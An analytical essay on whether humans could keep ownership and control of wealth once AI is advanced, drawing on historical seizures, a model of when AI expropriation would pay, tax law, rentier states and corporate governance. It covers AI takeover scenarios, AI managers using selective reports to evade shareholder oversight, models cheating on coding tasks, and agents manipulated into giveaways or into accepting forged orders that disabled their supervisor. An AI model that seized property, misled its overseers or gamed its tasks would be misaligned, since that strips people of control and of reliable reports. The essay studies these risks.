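Lermen accepts that a group of unaligned AIs might respect each other's property because fighting would use up more resources. He doesn't think they would extend this to humans, who would not be parties to the agreement. Dogs claim territory by marking trees and humans claim property by signing contracts, and he expects AIs to have a system of their own. An AI might not need to break human law, since it could probably persuade people to sign everything away. *Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is just as dismissive of the assumption that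 property rights assigned by humans would survive.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Lermen that this was one possible scenario among many and worth considering. He agreed that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything." Assadi, whose argument is mainly about misaligned AIs, is much less pessimistic.

Lermen and Alexander mainly disagreed about aligned AI. Lermen thinks an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took charge. Alexander thinks companies are more likely to build AIs that follow a written specification, much as a good remote worker follows instructions. These AIs would serve their users, obey the law and defer to some kind of board. If that kind of alignment lasted until AIs far surpassed humans, existing property could last too, because the people running companies and governments are rich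 and would want to keep it, and nobody would have time to design a replacement. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander also considers AIs that even out human wealth, but he isn't optimistic, because companies would have to tell the AIs to use their own moral judgement.

One reader objected that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they can't really have absorbed their specifications. Alexander answered that he wasn't calling them fully aligned. He said that if humanity survives, somebody will have found a method that works for much more capable systems, and he saw no reason it shouldn't be this one. Another reader asked what would stop a whole company from aligning its AI to itself at everyone else's expense.

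A third reader said that by the end of AI 2027's slowdown scenario, which Alexander had recommended as an illustration, a small Oversight Committee seemed to have replaced shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander replied that the committee would consist of government and business leaders, perhaps including some of the largest shareholders, and that they might well keep money for the same reasons people keep it now. In such a world a shareholder might still receive dividends, which would preserve her income right, but her control right would be worth little unless she sat on the committee.

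### What happened after past seizures

Assadi's main historical evidence that expropriation ruins an economy is Soviet "war communism". Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates that Russian national income, measured within fixed borders, was nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917 and more than three-fifths below it by 1921, so output more than halved in four years. The paper also estimates that war, famine and disease caused 13 million premature deaths between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight on the battlefields of the First World War.

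War communism was only partly to blame for this catastrophe, because a civil war was going on at the same time. Food shortages in the cities had already helped to bring down the tsar, and the Bolsheviks inherited a collapsing distribution system. The statistics are also poorest for 1918, the first full year of Bolshevik rule. In *Russia's Real National Income*, a 2010 summary of the same research, Harrison and Markevich wrote that output under "War Communism" was worse than historians had thought. In the corresponding sentence of the 2011 paper, they refer to the Civil War instead. Both descriptions are fair, since war communism and the Civil War cover the same years.

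The recovery doesn't separate the effects of expropriation from those of civil war either, because the fighting ended and the government allowed private trade again at about the same time. By 1928 total output was almost 10 percent higher than in 1913, though income per person was still about 3 percent lower. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012) describes a gentle decline until 1917, followed by the greatest economic disaster of Russia's twentieth century. It is reasonable to conclude that expropriation combined with civil war is ruinous, but we don't know how much of the ruin expropriation would have caused by itself.

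Russia may be a poor guide to the case of idle human owners for another reason. The Bolsheviks took grain from the peasants who grew it, and peasants who expect to lose their grain have good reason to sow less. AIs that took land and shares from passive owners would not be taking from anyone whose work they needed.

The land reforms in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea after the Second World War are a closer match. Many of the landlords were passive owners who lived on rent from tenants. In the late 1940s the Japanese government bought most of the tenanted land at fixed prices and resold it to the people who farmed it. Inflation soon made the landlords' payments almost worthless, and the share of farmland under tenancy fell from nearly half to about a tenth. South Korea paid its landlords one and a half times a year's harvest, in bonds that lost much of their value during the Korean War. Taiwan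 paid two and a half times the annual main crop, partly in bonds and partly in shares of state companies.

These governments took property without full payment, and no general collapse followed. All three economies were among the fastest-growing in the world in the following decades. Land reform was only one possible cause, alongside American aid, education and exports, and economists disagree about how much it contributed. But seizing landlords' fields evidently didn't stop factory owners from investing. The reforms had clear limits, and the people who farmed the land benefited.

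This is close to what Filan and Grace would predict. A rule that takes only from idle owners may not frighten owners who work. Still, the landlords kept their lives, their votes and usually some land, so these reforms are no guide to how AIs would behave if they wanted to take everything.

Assadi argues that conquerors able to seize property have seldom done so. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He regards the removal of the Cherokee from their lands in the 1830s as an expensive mistake. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the Cherokee to farm more intensively, so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in a partly forced sale. Many Cherokee did change how they farmed, but Andrew Jackson took the land anyway. Other tribes then had little reason to trust the United States,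 which made later wars longer and costlier.

Even so, the removal doesn't seem to have made American settlers fear for their own farms, since they were clearly distinct from the people being removed. And even under the policy that Assadi calls economically rational, though not just, the Cherokee would have lost most of what they had.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible example of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. British colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors to a remote settlement. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system or authority to negotiate with. AIs would at least have started out inside human law. But Filan noted that the gap in ability between AIs and humans might eventually become just as large.

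Another lesson Filan drew from the Cherokee case is that property rights are hard to restore once broken. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take something from humans. With 200 such AIs deciding independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

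### How much damage would deter a seizure

Assadi's argument depends on the damage a seizure would do, but neither he nor his critics work out how much damage would deter one. A simple illustration, not taken from any of them, gives a rough idea.

Suppose humans own and control a fraction h of all wealth, and AIs with goals of their own hold the remaining 1 − h. The AIs can seize everything, but doing so destroys a fraction d of all wealth, including their own. They end up with 1 − d instead of 1 − h, so as a group they gain if d is smaller than h.

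If humans hold 90 percent of all wealth, the AIs gain by seizing it unless the seizure destroys more than 90 percent of the total. If humans hold 1 percent, the AIs lose if the seizure destroys more than 1 percent. The table shows the outcomes when total wealth is 100 units and seizure destroys a fifth of it.

| Human share before | AI wealth before | AI wealth after | Change for the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
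| 99 percent | 1 | 80 | 80 times as much |
| 90 percent | 10 | 80 | 8 times as much |
| 50 percent | 50 | 80 | 60 percent more |
| 20 percent | 80 | 80 | none |
| 10 percent | 90 | 80 | 11 percent less |
| 1 percent | 99 | 80 | 19 percent less |

A fifth is not an especially low figure for d. Suppose seizure caused a collapse like Russia's, in which output fell by 60 percent for eight years and then returned to its old level. If the AIs valued each year's output 5 percent less than the previous year's, they would lose about 20 percent of the value of all future output. That loss would deter them only if humans held less than 20 percent.

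AIs' fear of being robbed next adds to the deterrent, but not by enough to protect a large human share. A weak AI might receive a part of the seized property proportional to its own wealth, then face an even chance of losing everything to stronger AIs. If humans hold 90 percent of all wealth and seizure destroys a fifth of the total, this AI would still end up, on average, with four times what it had. If humans hold 10 percent and seizure destroys only 5 percent, a 6 percent chance of losing everything later is enough to deter it.

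Hanson wrote that the group being robbed would have to be large enough for the robbery to pay. He meant this as reassurance, and it is reassuring for a small group of human retirees. But the deterrent weakens as the group's share of wealth grows, and in the fixed-share argument humans keep 99 percent of everything. AIs that seized that share would end up 50 times as rich even if they destroyed half the world's wealth in the process.

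The illustration is crude, mainly because d would depend on circumstances. Humans who still controlled most of the world's wealth might be able to sabotage much of it, which would make d larger. But if Filan is right that AIs could cut out idle humans without alarming anyone useful, d might be close to zero, and then even a 1 percent share would be unsafe.

The AIs also wouldn't have to take everything. Under the kind of pressure Jefferson had in mind, humans might give up nine-tenths of their holdings. That would reduce a human share of 90 percent to 9 percent, with much less destruction than a war would cause. In a rich enough economy, people could live very well on that 9 percent, but they would no longer decide how most of the world's resources were used.

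Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He doesn't expect humans to keep most of the property in either case.

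## Losing ownership through taxes, nationalisation and changes in the law

A government can take most of an asset's value while the owner keeps legal title to it. AIs with savings might hesitate to rob people for fear of being robbed later, but hardly anyone fears a legislature that raises a tax rate by half a percent. The second premise of the fixed-share argument therefore has to hold against government action, including lawful action, as well as robbery.

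### How an owner can keep the title and lose the value

After 35 years of a 2 percent annual wealth tax, an owner has about half the wealth she would have had without it. She may still be richer than when she started if her investments earn more than 2 percent a year, and nobody has disputed that she owns them.

Whether such a tax lowers the human share of wealth depends on who gets the revenue. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at the same rate τ, whoever owns it, and invests the revenue. It gives a fraction f of these investments to people and keeps the rest. If all wealth otherwise grows equally fast, a year of the tax changes the share that people own themselves from s to

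(1 − τ)s + τf

If people get back a share of tax revenue equal to their share of wealth, their share of wealth stays the same. If they get back a smaller share, their share of wealth falls towards that level, and a lower tax rate only slows the fall. For example, suppose people own 90 percent of all wealth, the tax takes 2 percent of wealth a year, and people get back 30 percent of the revenue. They own about 60 percent after 35 years and 38 percent after a century. The government's part remains under human control only if people control the government.

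Inflation hurts owners whose assets pay a fixed sum of money. Hyperinflation made German citizens' bonds worthless in 1922 and 1923, without the government having to confiscate them. Slower inflation has a similar effect over a longer time. The US has had the third-lowest inflation of the 35 markets in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026), yet a dollar in 1900 bought as much as $38 does now. Shares offer more protection because companies can raise their prices, although Dimson and colleagues find that real returns on shares also tend to be lower when inflation is high.

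A government can also make owners sell. If it pays 40 percent of the market price, it has in effect taken the other 60 percent. It may not need to buy all the shares to gain control. In August 1969, President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia invited the foreign companies that mined the country's copper to sell 51 percent of their shares. According to Minor's *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, company officials had discussed a hypothetical takeover eight months earlier and had not objected to the idea. A company that sells 51 percent keeps nearly half of the income rights but loses its majority of the votes.

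Owners have sometimes kept control of their firms after losing legal title to them. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports that some analysts in Morocco argued that the foreign owners of firms nationalised by King Hassan went on running them as before.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Russian government stopped most Western investors from selling their Russian shares or taking dividends out of the country. They still legally owned the shares, but the shares were worth almost nothing to them. The trade publication Investment Officer, reporting on the 2026 yearbook, lists both 1917 and 2022 as total losses of the Russian market.

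### Taxing a home at what a data centre would pay

Some economists, following the nineteenth-century writer Henry George, favour a tax on the value of land but not of anything built on it. An owner owes the same tax whether she builds a factory or grows roses, so she has a reason to put the land to its most valuable use or sell it to someone who will. In an economy run by AIs, the most valuable use of a plot might be a data centre, and a person living there might not be able to afford to stay.

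Suppose the tax is 80 percent of the yearly rent that the highest bidder would pay for the bare plot. A family whose plot would rent for $5,000 today owes $4,000. If a data-centre company then becomes willing to pay $200,000, the family's tax bill rises to $160,000. Even at a 30 percent annual return, the median American household's entire wealth would earn less than half the new tax bill.

The family can sell, but a buyer would owe the same tax and keep only $40,000 of the $200,000. An investor who wants a 30 percent return would pay about $133,000 for the plot, compared with $667,000 without the tax. The family would leave with some money and have to look for land that no machine could use profitably.

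*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials through ordinary market competition. For residential land this is far-fetched today, because data centres need cheap electricity more than they need suburban plots, but it becomes less so if the economy doubles many times while the amount of land stays the same. A family that owns its home can turn down every offer, but under a land tax each higher offer would raise its tax bill. Tenants can't turn down offers for their homes, whether or not the land is taxed.

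One reply is that people should own more than their homes. Suppose the family also held shares in the whole economy that paid $10,000 a year. If those dividends rose fortyfold along with land rents, the family would receive $400,000 and have $240,000 left after the tax. If the dividends rose only tenfold, to $100,000, they would have to move. The reply therefore doesn't help people who own no shares, but it works for people who own enough, provided their shares grow about as fast as land rents. That last condition is close to the fourth premise, that human wealth grows as fast as all other wealth.

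Gold, which people often suggest as a safe store of wealth, would have done much worse than shares. Dimson and colleagues calculate that its inflation-adjusted dollar price has risen 5.2-fold since 1900, while an investment in US shares has grown 3,296-fold. A tax of 1 percent a year would have reduced gold's 5.2-fold increase to about 1.5-fold.

A harder problem for the reply is that whoever can tax land can also tax shares. AIs that made the laws and cared nothing for people could tax idle savings, or even the carbon in human bodies, until no human could afford to live. Assadi and Hanson would probably answer, as they do about robbery, that AIs that did this would have to worry about others doing the same to them.

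That answer seems weaker for taxes than for robbery. A land tax applies to everyone equally, and an AI that runs a data centre can pay it from the data centre's earnings, so it has little reason to feel threatened by the eviction of a neighbour who can't pay. Even without hostile AIs, a well-meaning human government might adopt the tax because landowners can't respond by producing less land, which makes it one of the least damaging ways to raise money. Residents would get the revenue back only if the government chose to return it.

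### How often governments have taken property

In 1900, Russia's stock market was only slightly smaller than Germany's, according to MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom*. Russian shareholders lost everything after the 1917 revolution, as Chinese shareholders did after 1949. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets* notes that the Communist governments in Russia, China and Eastern Europe paid investors no compensation. It adds that even the threat of nationalisation can hold down returns for decades.

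Losses like these are easy to overlook because people often estimate long-run returns from American data alone. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, American shares rose by 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8 percent. Leaving out dividends, an investment would multiply by about 23 over 75 years at the American rate and not quite double at the median rate. War, financial crises and slow growth also explain part of the gap.

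An investor who spread her money across the world would have done much better than one in the median market. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares several world indices from an earlier version of the research. One index counts only the period since each market's last interruption, and rose by 5.35 percent a year. Another includes the failed markets, assuming that each lost half its value, and rose by 4.74 percent a year. By the end, an investor in the second index would have had about a third less than an investor in the first.

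Losing a third over three-quarters of a century is tolerable, but the estimate may be too low. The series begins in 1921, after the Russian shareholders had lost everything, and half is a generous assumption for a market like China's. Spreading investments across countries also protects owners only if governments don't all turn against them at once. In the twentieth century, a revolution in one country usually didn't affect property in most others. If governments stopped protecting human owners because AI had made people unnecessary, it might happen in many countries within a few years.

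The best counts of nationalisation in individual industries cover foreign companies in developing countries. Kennedy reports 598 acts of expropriation in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985, most of them in the 1970s. Each act covers all the firms in one industry that a government forced to give up ownership in one year, so the takeover of 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka might count the same as the takeover of a single copper company in Chile. The number of acts is therefore a poor measure of the value taken. M. L. Williams estimated in 1975 that governments had taken, without compensation, about a fifth of the value of all foreign investment held or made in developing countries between 1956 and 1972.

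Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those countries, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts, or about 13 each, while the rest averaged fewer than one. According to Kennedy, 19 of the 28 came to power through coups, revolutions or violent struggles for independence. Seven others came to power through elections or peaceful independence movements, so a peaceful route to power did not guarantee that a government would not take property.

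Kennedy thinks these governments were reacting against dependence on foreigners, who often owned the oil, the mines and the banks. Minor puts more weight on economic failure. He tried to reproduce an earlier finding that internal war made expropriation more likely, but internal war explained only 6.5 percent of the variation among 50 countries. Unstable export earnings were the strongest predictor in the original study, and he reports that later work confirmed this.

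Minor's explanation is more reassuring than Kennedy's for owners in an AI economy, since governments may have less reason to seize anything when the economy is growing very fast. By Kennedy's explanation, a few companies that owned the AI systems a whole country depended on would be in much the same position as foreign oil companies in the 1960s.

Expropriation became rare in the 1980s, and Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, judged it unlikely to return in the near future. It became more common again from the mid-1990s, especially in mining and oil, but remained less common than in the 1970s. Kennedy lists four reasons that the political scientist Stephen Kobrin proposed for the earlier decline: governments had already nationalised the most sensitive industries, memories of colonial rule had faded, governments needed foreign capital, and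 officials had become better at regulating companies without owning them. A government that can get what it wants from a company through rules and taxes has less need to seize it, but the company's passive owners may not be much better off.

All these seizures moved property from some people to others, or to states that people ran, so none of them changed the human share of wealth. If voters nationalised an AI company today, they might even increase the influence of people who own nothing. The danger to the human share comes from governments that no longer do what people want.

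### Whether states protect people they do not need

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states look after their citizens largely because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff government offices and fight wars. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey him, and they may refuse, or let somebody overthrow him, if he treats the population they come from too badly. If AI did all this work, the government could keep its revenue and its army while ignoring its citizens.

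The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource and so depend less on taxes. Their governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, expects powerful institutions that replace their workers with AI to face similar incentives, with higher stakes. These institutions would earn nothing from educating people or preparing them for jobs, so they would have little reason to fund either.

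Redistribution might make this worse. According to Kulveit and colleagues, if people came to live on payments from the state, the state would gain economic leverage over them as they lost theirs over the state. A shareholder is in a somewhat better position, because her dividends don't depend on a yearly budget. But she would still pay taxes, and as a passive owner she couldn't stop production in protest, as workers can by refusing to work. If she sold her shares, the factory would still pay the same tax. She has more leverage if she can move her capital abroad, or if she has control rights she can use.

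Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. Each rich person contributes partly because courts funded by the others' taxes would punish them for cheating on their own. This arrangement could survive even if nobody needed the recipients' work, though Trammell and Ho can see why people might want a stronger guarantee.

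The comparison with pensioners overlooks much of what protects them. Pensioners vote, and in many countries they vote more often than the young. Their working children would have to support them if the state did not. Younger voters expect to be old one day, and most pensioners worked and paid taxes for decades in return for the promise of a pension. Under full automation, people would still have votes, at least at first, but they would have no working relatives, and AIs would not expect to become elderly humans.

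People who have been unable to work since birth are a better test, because nobody is repaying them for past work. Rich countries support them too, which suggests that voters' sympathy has some effect. But self-interest may also explain this support, since these people have working relatives and any voter might have a disabled child.

The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Most published studies find that oil wealth harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, or an effect only under particular conditions, and a few find a benefit. Countries that had strong institutions before they found oil seem to do better. Norway uses its oil fund to pay for public services, and Alaska pays its residents a dividend. But every oil state still needs human officials and soldiers, so a state that needed none might treat its people worse than any oil state does.

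Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive generous benefits but have little say in how their rulers govern. Their case suggests that a state may keep its people comfortable even when it doesn't need their taxes. If automation increased output a hundredfold, a government could give everyone today's average income with 1 percent of it. People would live decently, but others would decide how to use the remaining 99 percent.

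Even if the pensioner comparison holds, it supports the hope of a decent income much better than the hope of a fixed share, because pensioners don't own a fixed fraction of the economy and politicians can change what they receive. To keep a fixed share, people would need enough political power to block or reverse any tax that moved wealth away from them, and the government's machines would have to obey the laws people voted for. There is no precedent for people keeping such power when the state doesn't need their work, because states have needed most of their people to work ever since Germany introduced the first national old-age pension in 1889.

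## Whether shareholders can direct managers more capable than themselves

The third premise of the fixed-share argument is that owning capital gives people control of it as well as income from it. People doubted this about large companies long before AI management was proposed. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest American companies outside banking by who controlled them. Shareholders with a majority of the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies. Managers controlled 44 percent, because no shareholder owned enough stock to challenge them. The largest shareholder of American Telephone and Telegraph, for example, owned less than 1 percent of it. For about half of the companies they classed as manager-controlled, Berle and Means presumed that managers were in control because they knew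 of no large shareholder.

Shareholders stopped deciding what to do with their property, a change Berle and Means called the separation of ownership and control. In exchange, they got an asset they could sell at any time and never had to look after. This suited them as long as the managers' goals roughly matched their own. Managers with other goals can overpay themselves. They can also decide what the company builds and whom it serves, which matters more for the human share of control.

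The human managers of 1932 were not much more capable than their larger shareholders. AI managers might work far faster than shareholders and understand the business much better, while shareholders' legal powers stayed the same. *An Overview of the Stockholder's Statutory Right to Corporate Books and Records* (McIntyre, 2007) describes the usual American arrangement, in which shareholders elect a board to oversee the company and the board hires officers to run it day to day. A shareholder who dislikes the result can vote against the directors, sue them, sell her shares or demand to see the company's records.

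### Voting for directors

To vote well, shareholders have to know how the directors have performed and whether anyone else would do better. They usually elect directors once a year. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, managers can't simply skip the election, because a court can order a meeting if a company goes 13 months without one. But the board's candidates usually run unopposed, and anyone who wants to nominate rivals has to pay for a campaign.

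Shareholder campaigns to replace directors sometimes work. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02 percent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three of the twelve seats on its board. It succeeded because the largest index-fund managers voted for some of its candidates.

Index funds buy shares in proportion to a stock index, without judging the companies in it. The political scientist Bo Rothstein reports in *When capital relinquishes ownership* (Social Europe, 2021) that index funds held almost half of all fund capital in the United States by 2019. Pension funds and other institutions controlled more than 80 percent of the shares on the Swedish stock exchange. Most people who save through such funds don't think of themselves as owners, and few have opinions about how the companies should operate. Index funds do vote, as the Exxon vote shows, so Rothstein overstates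 when he says they exercise no ownership power at all. But they have small staffs for thousands of companies, and they rarely challenge management on their own initiative.

A more capable manager could make this right nearly useless without removing it. If AI managers worked fifty times as fast as people, they would do fifty years' work between annual meetings. They could sign twenty-year contracts the week after a vote, or move the most important projects into a joint venture whose directors the shareholders don't elect. By the time shareholders had noticed a decision and organised against it, reversing it might cost more than keeping it. Some companies also elect only a third of their directors each year, so even a united majority of shareholders needs two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

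Other companies give outside shareholders too few votes to win. With dual-class shares, a company sells the public one kind of share and gives its founders another that carries more votes. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The average for the previous 45 years was about 10 percent.

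Investors don't seem to have lost money by accepting a lack of control. Ritter measured the returns of technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards over the three years after listing. Those with dual-class shares returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. Part of the difference is probably selection, since the founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. Still, the figures fit the idea that a passive owner can do well out of a company she cannot direct.

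### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides its stock into five classes. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) summarises the final prospectus, which gives the board seven seats.

| Holder | Class | Claim on profits | Vote for directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T (one share) | no | elects four of the seven |
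| Company belonging to the seven co-founders | F (one share) | no | 50.1 percent of the vote for the other three |
| Public investors, and the founders' ordinary shares | A | yes | 49.9 percent of the vote for the other three |
| Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | N | yes | none |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | no | votes only on certain limited matters |

Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of the company and have no general vote. The public can vote its Class A shares, but according to Lichtenberg, the filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Their votes matter mainly when no majority of the founders can agree on how to cast the votes of the founders' special share, which are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special share disappears once the founders' company has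 had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

Shareholders don't choose the trustees either. Zinner reports that the existing trustees appoint new ones, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. One of their four board seats carries an additional approval requirement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in it, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy, so they influence the company mainly through the directors they pick.

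Before the listing, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. But the trust agreement, which isn't public, presumably lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

So a member of the public who buys Anthropic shares gets a right to income but almost no control, and premise 3 is already false for her. This doesn't lower the human share of control, because the founders and trustees are human. Outside shareholders might also have used their votes to push for profit at the expense of safety. But human control of the company then depends on about a dozen people being able to direct it. If Claude came to do most of the company's work, including preparing the papers that directors read,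 those few people would face the difficulty that ordinary shareholders face now.

A legal right to dismiss a manager can also fail when someone uses it. The board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, removed the chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days. In a law article on AI companies' governance, Fan and Nguyen list a "management coup" among the results of OpenAI's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a business. Nobody disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and without them the board would have controlled very little. A board whose company relied on AI workers would be stronger if the workers obeyed it and even weaker if they sided with an AI manager.

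### Suing the directors

A shareholder can sue directors on the company's behalf if they break their duties to it. To do so she must know that something went wrong, find enough evidence to persuade a judge to hear the case, and then wait, often for years. The judge will mostly consider whether the directors acted honestly, informed themselves properly and had no conflict of interest, not whether they made a good decision.

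An AI manager could help directors pass that test every time by writing a thorough memo for each decision, with alternatives and risks, so that the record showed a well-informed board. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. If the AI used accurate but selective reports to steer the company towards its own ends, the directors would have done nothing wrong. The shareholder couldn't sue the AI either, because it isn't a legal person.

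Suing has also become harder for a reason unrelated to AI, which is that Delaware changed its company law in March 2025. According to *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (Schwartz, Frawley and Weinberg, 2025), most deals between a company and a controlling shareholder, such as a founder who sells the company another of his businesses, are now safe from challenge if a committee of at least two independent directors approves them, or if most of the votes from shareholders with no stake in the deal favour them. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals. Courts must also presume that a director is independent if she meets the stock exchange's definition, unless the shareholder who is suing makes detailed allegations to the contrary. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the main provisions in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality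 of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

Texas went further in the same year. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29*, courts presume that directors of listed companies act in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder has to rebut one of these presumptions and then prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A director who approved whatever an AI recommended without understanding it would probably be safe from liability.

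The Texas law also lets a listed company bar suits by shareholders who own less than a set threshold, which can be as high as 3 percent. The car maker Tesla adopted the 3 percent threshold within days, when a stake of that size was worth more than $30 billion. Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but if each had only a few thousand dollars in stock, millions of them would have to find one another and join together.

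Both laws address a real complaint that some lawyers sue over almost every large deal and settle for a fee. Schwartz and his colleagues, who advise companies, welcome the greater certainty. They also report that Delaware's legislators acted quickly to stop companies from moving to other states. This suggests that managers can lawfully weaken shareholders' right to sue by proposing to move to a state with friendlier rules, because the first state may change its own rules to keep them. Shareholders usually have to approve a move, but Tesla's shareholders approved one from Delaware to Texas in 2024. AI systems that managed thousands of companies could put far more pressure on legislators without breaking any law.

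### Selling the shares

Selling is the easiest option for a shareholder. She needs only a suspicion that the company will do worse than its share price implies, she can sell in seconds, and the exchange's clearing house ensures she is paid. If many shareholders sell, the price falls. The company then raises less money from any new shares it issues, and a buyer may take over the company cheaply and dismiss the managers.

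One shareholder's sale doesn't change managers' decisions, because it only passes her votes to the buyer. Managers can also protect themselves from the effects of a low share price. A company that pays for its growth out of profits doesn't need new shareholders. A board can keep out a hostile buyer with a "poison pill", a plan that lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase extra shares at a discount. Delaware's courts have allowed such plans since 1985.

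Selling shares helps a dissatisfied shareholder only if she can invest the money somewhere better. Index funds can't drop a company because they dislike its management. If similar AI systems ran every large company, even an investor who chose her own shares could only move her money from one such company to another. Humans as a group can't exit by selling while the law bars AIs from owning shares, because every buyer is another human or a company that humans own. If the law changed, a human who sold to an AI would get a fair price but reduce the share of capital that humans own.

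### Demanding information and audits

All these powers depend on knowing what the company is doing. Delaware lets a shareholder demand records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, she can go to court. In a case the Delaware courts decided in 2020, a shareholder named Woods wanted to know what her shares were worth and whether mismanagement explained the company's poor results. The company sent her a list of shareholders, its bylaws and eventually a summary of directors' fees. She had to sue for anything more, and the court found that she had a proper purpose.

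Since 2025, Delaware has limited shareholders' demands for company records mainly to formal documents, such as board minutes, annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Schwartz and colleagues explain that a shareholder who wants other records must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that those records are essential, which may be hard to do without having seen them. Texas excludes e-mails, text messages and "similar electronic communications" unless the message itself carries out an action of the company. It also lets a listed company refuse a demand that it reasonably connects with a lawsuit the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring against it.

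An AI-run company might do nearly all its deliberating in messages between AI agents. No Texas court has decided whether those messages count as "similar electronic communications", though they seem to. If they do, the shareholder would receive board minutes recording that the directors had considered and approved a proposal, but not the messages in which the agents chose which proposal to put before them.

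Full disclosure might not help a shareholder much. A company could satisfy any demand for disclosure by releasing a billion pages of its AI agents' messages, more than any human could read. Outside auditors check once a year whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances, usually by testing samples of transactions. They can find missing money, but they don't assess whether a new factory serves the shareholders' purposes or the manager's, and the accounts can be honest in either case.

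### Losing control before ownership

Beren Millidge, whose essay compares human owners to landed aristocrats, thinks humans could lose practical control well before they own less than AIs do. He argues that managers already have far more control of companies than investors do, because managers are there every day and care about one business, while investors spread their money and attention over many. In practice, ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would be smarter and faster than the owners and better at coordinating with each other, and they would work in new industries that humans barely understood. Shareholders could keep holding annual meetings after they had lost practical control.

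AI managers in early trials were far less capable than the ones this section considers. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an agent based on Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and lost roughly a fifth of its starting money. With newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped losing money by the end of the year.

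When the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar machine in late 2025, its reporters persuaded the agent running it to give away its inventory. An AI supervisor stopped the giveaway, so a reporter forged documents in which the board suspended the supervisor's authority. Both agents accepted them, and the business ended more than $1,000 in debt. A manager trying to obey its owners still has to be able to tell who they are and what they have decided, which premise 3 takes for granted.

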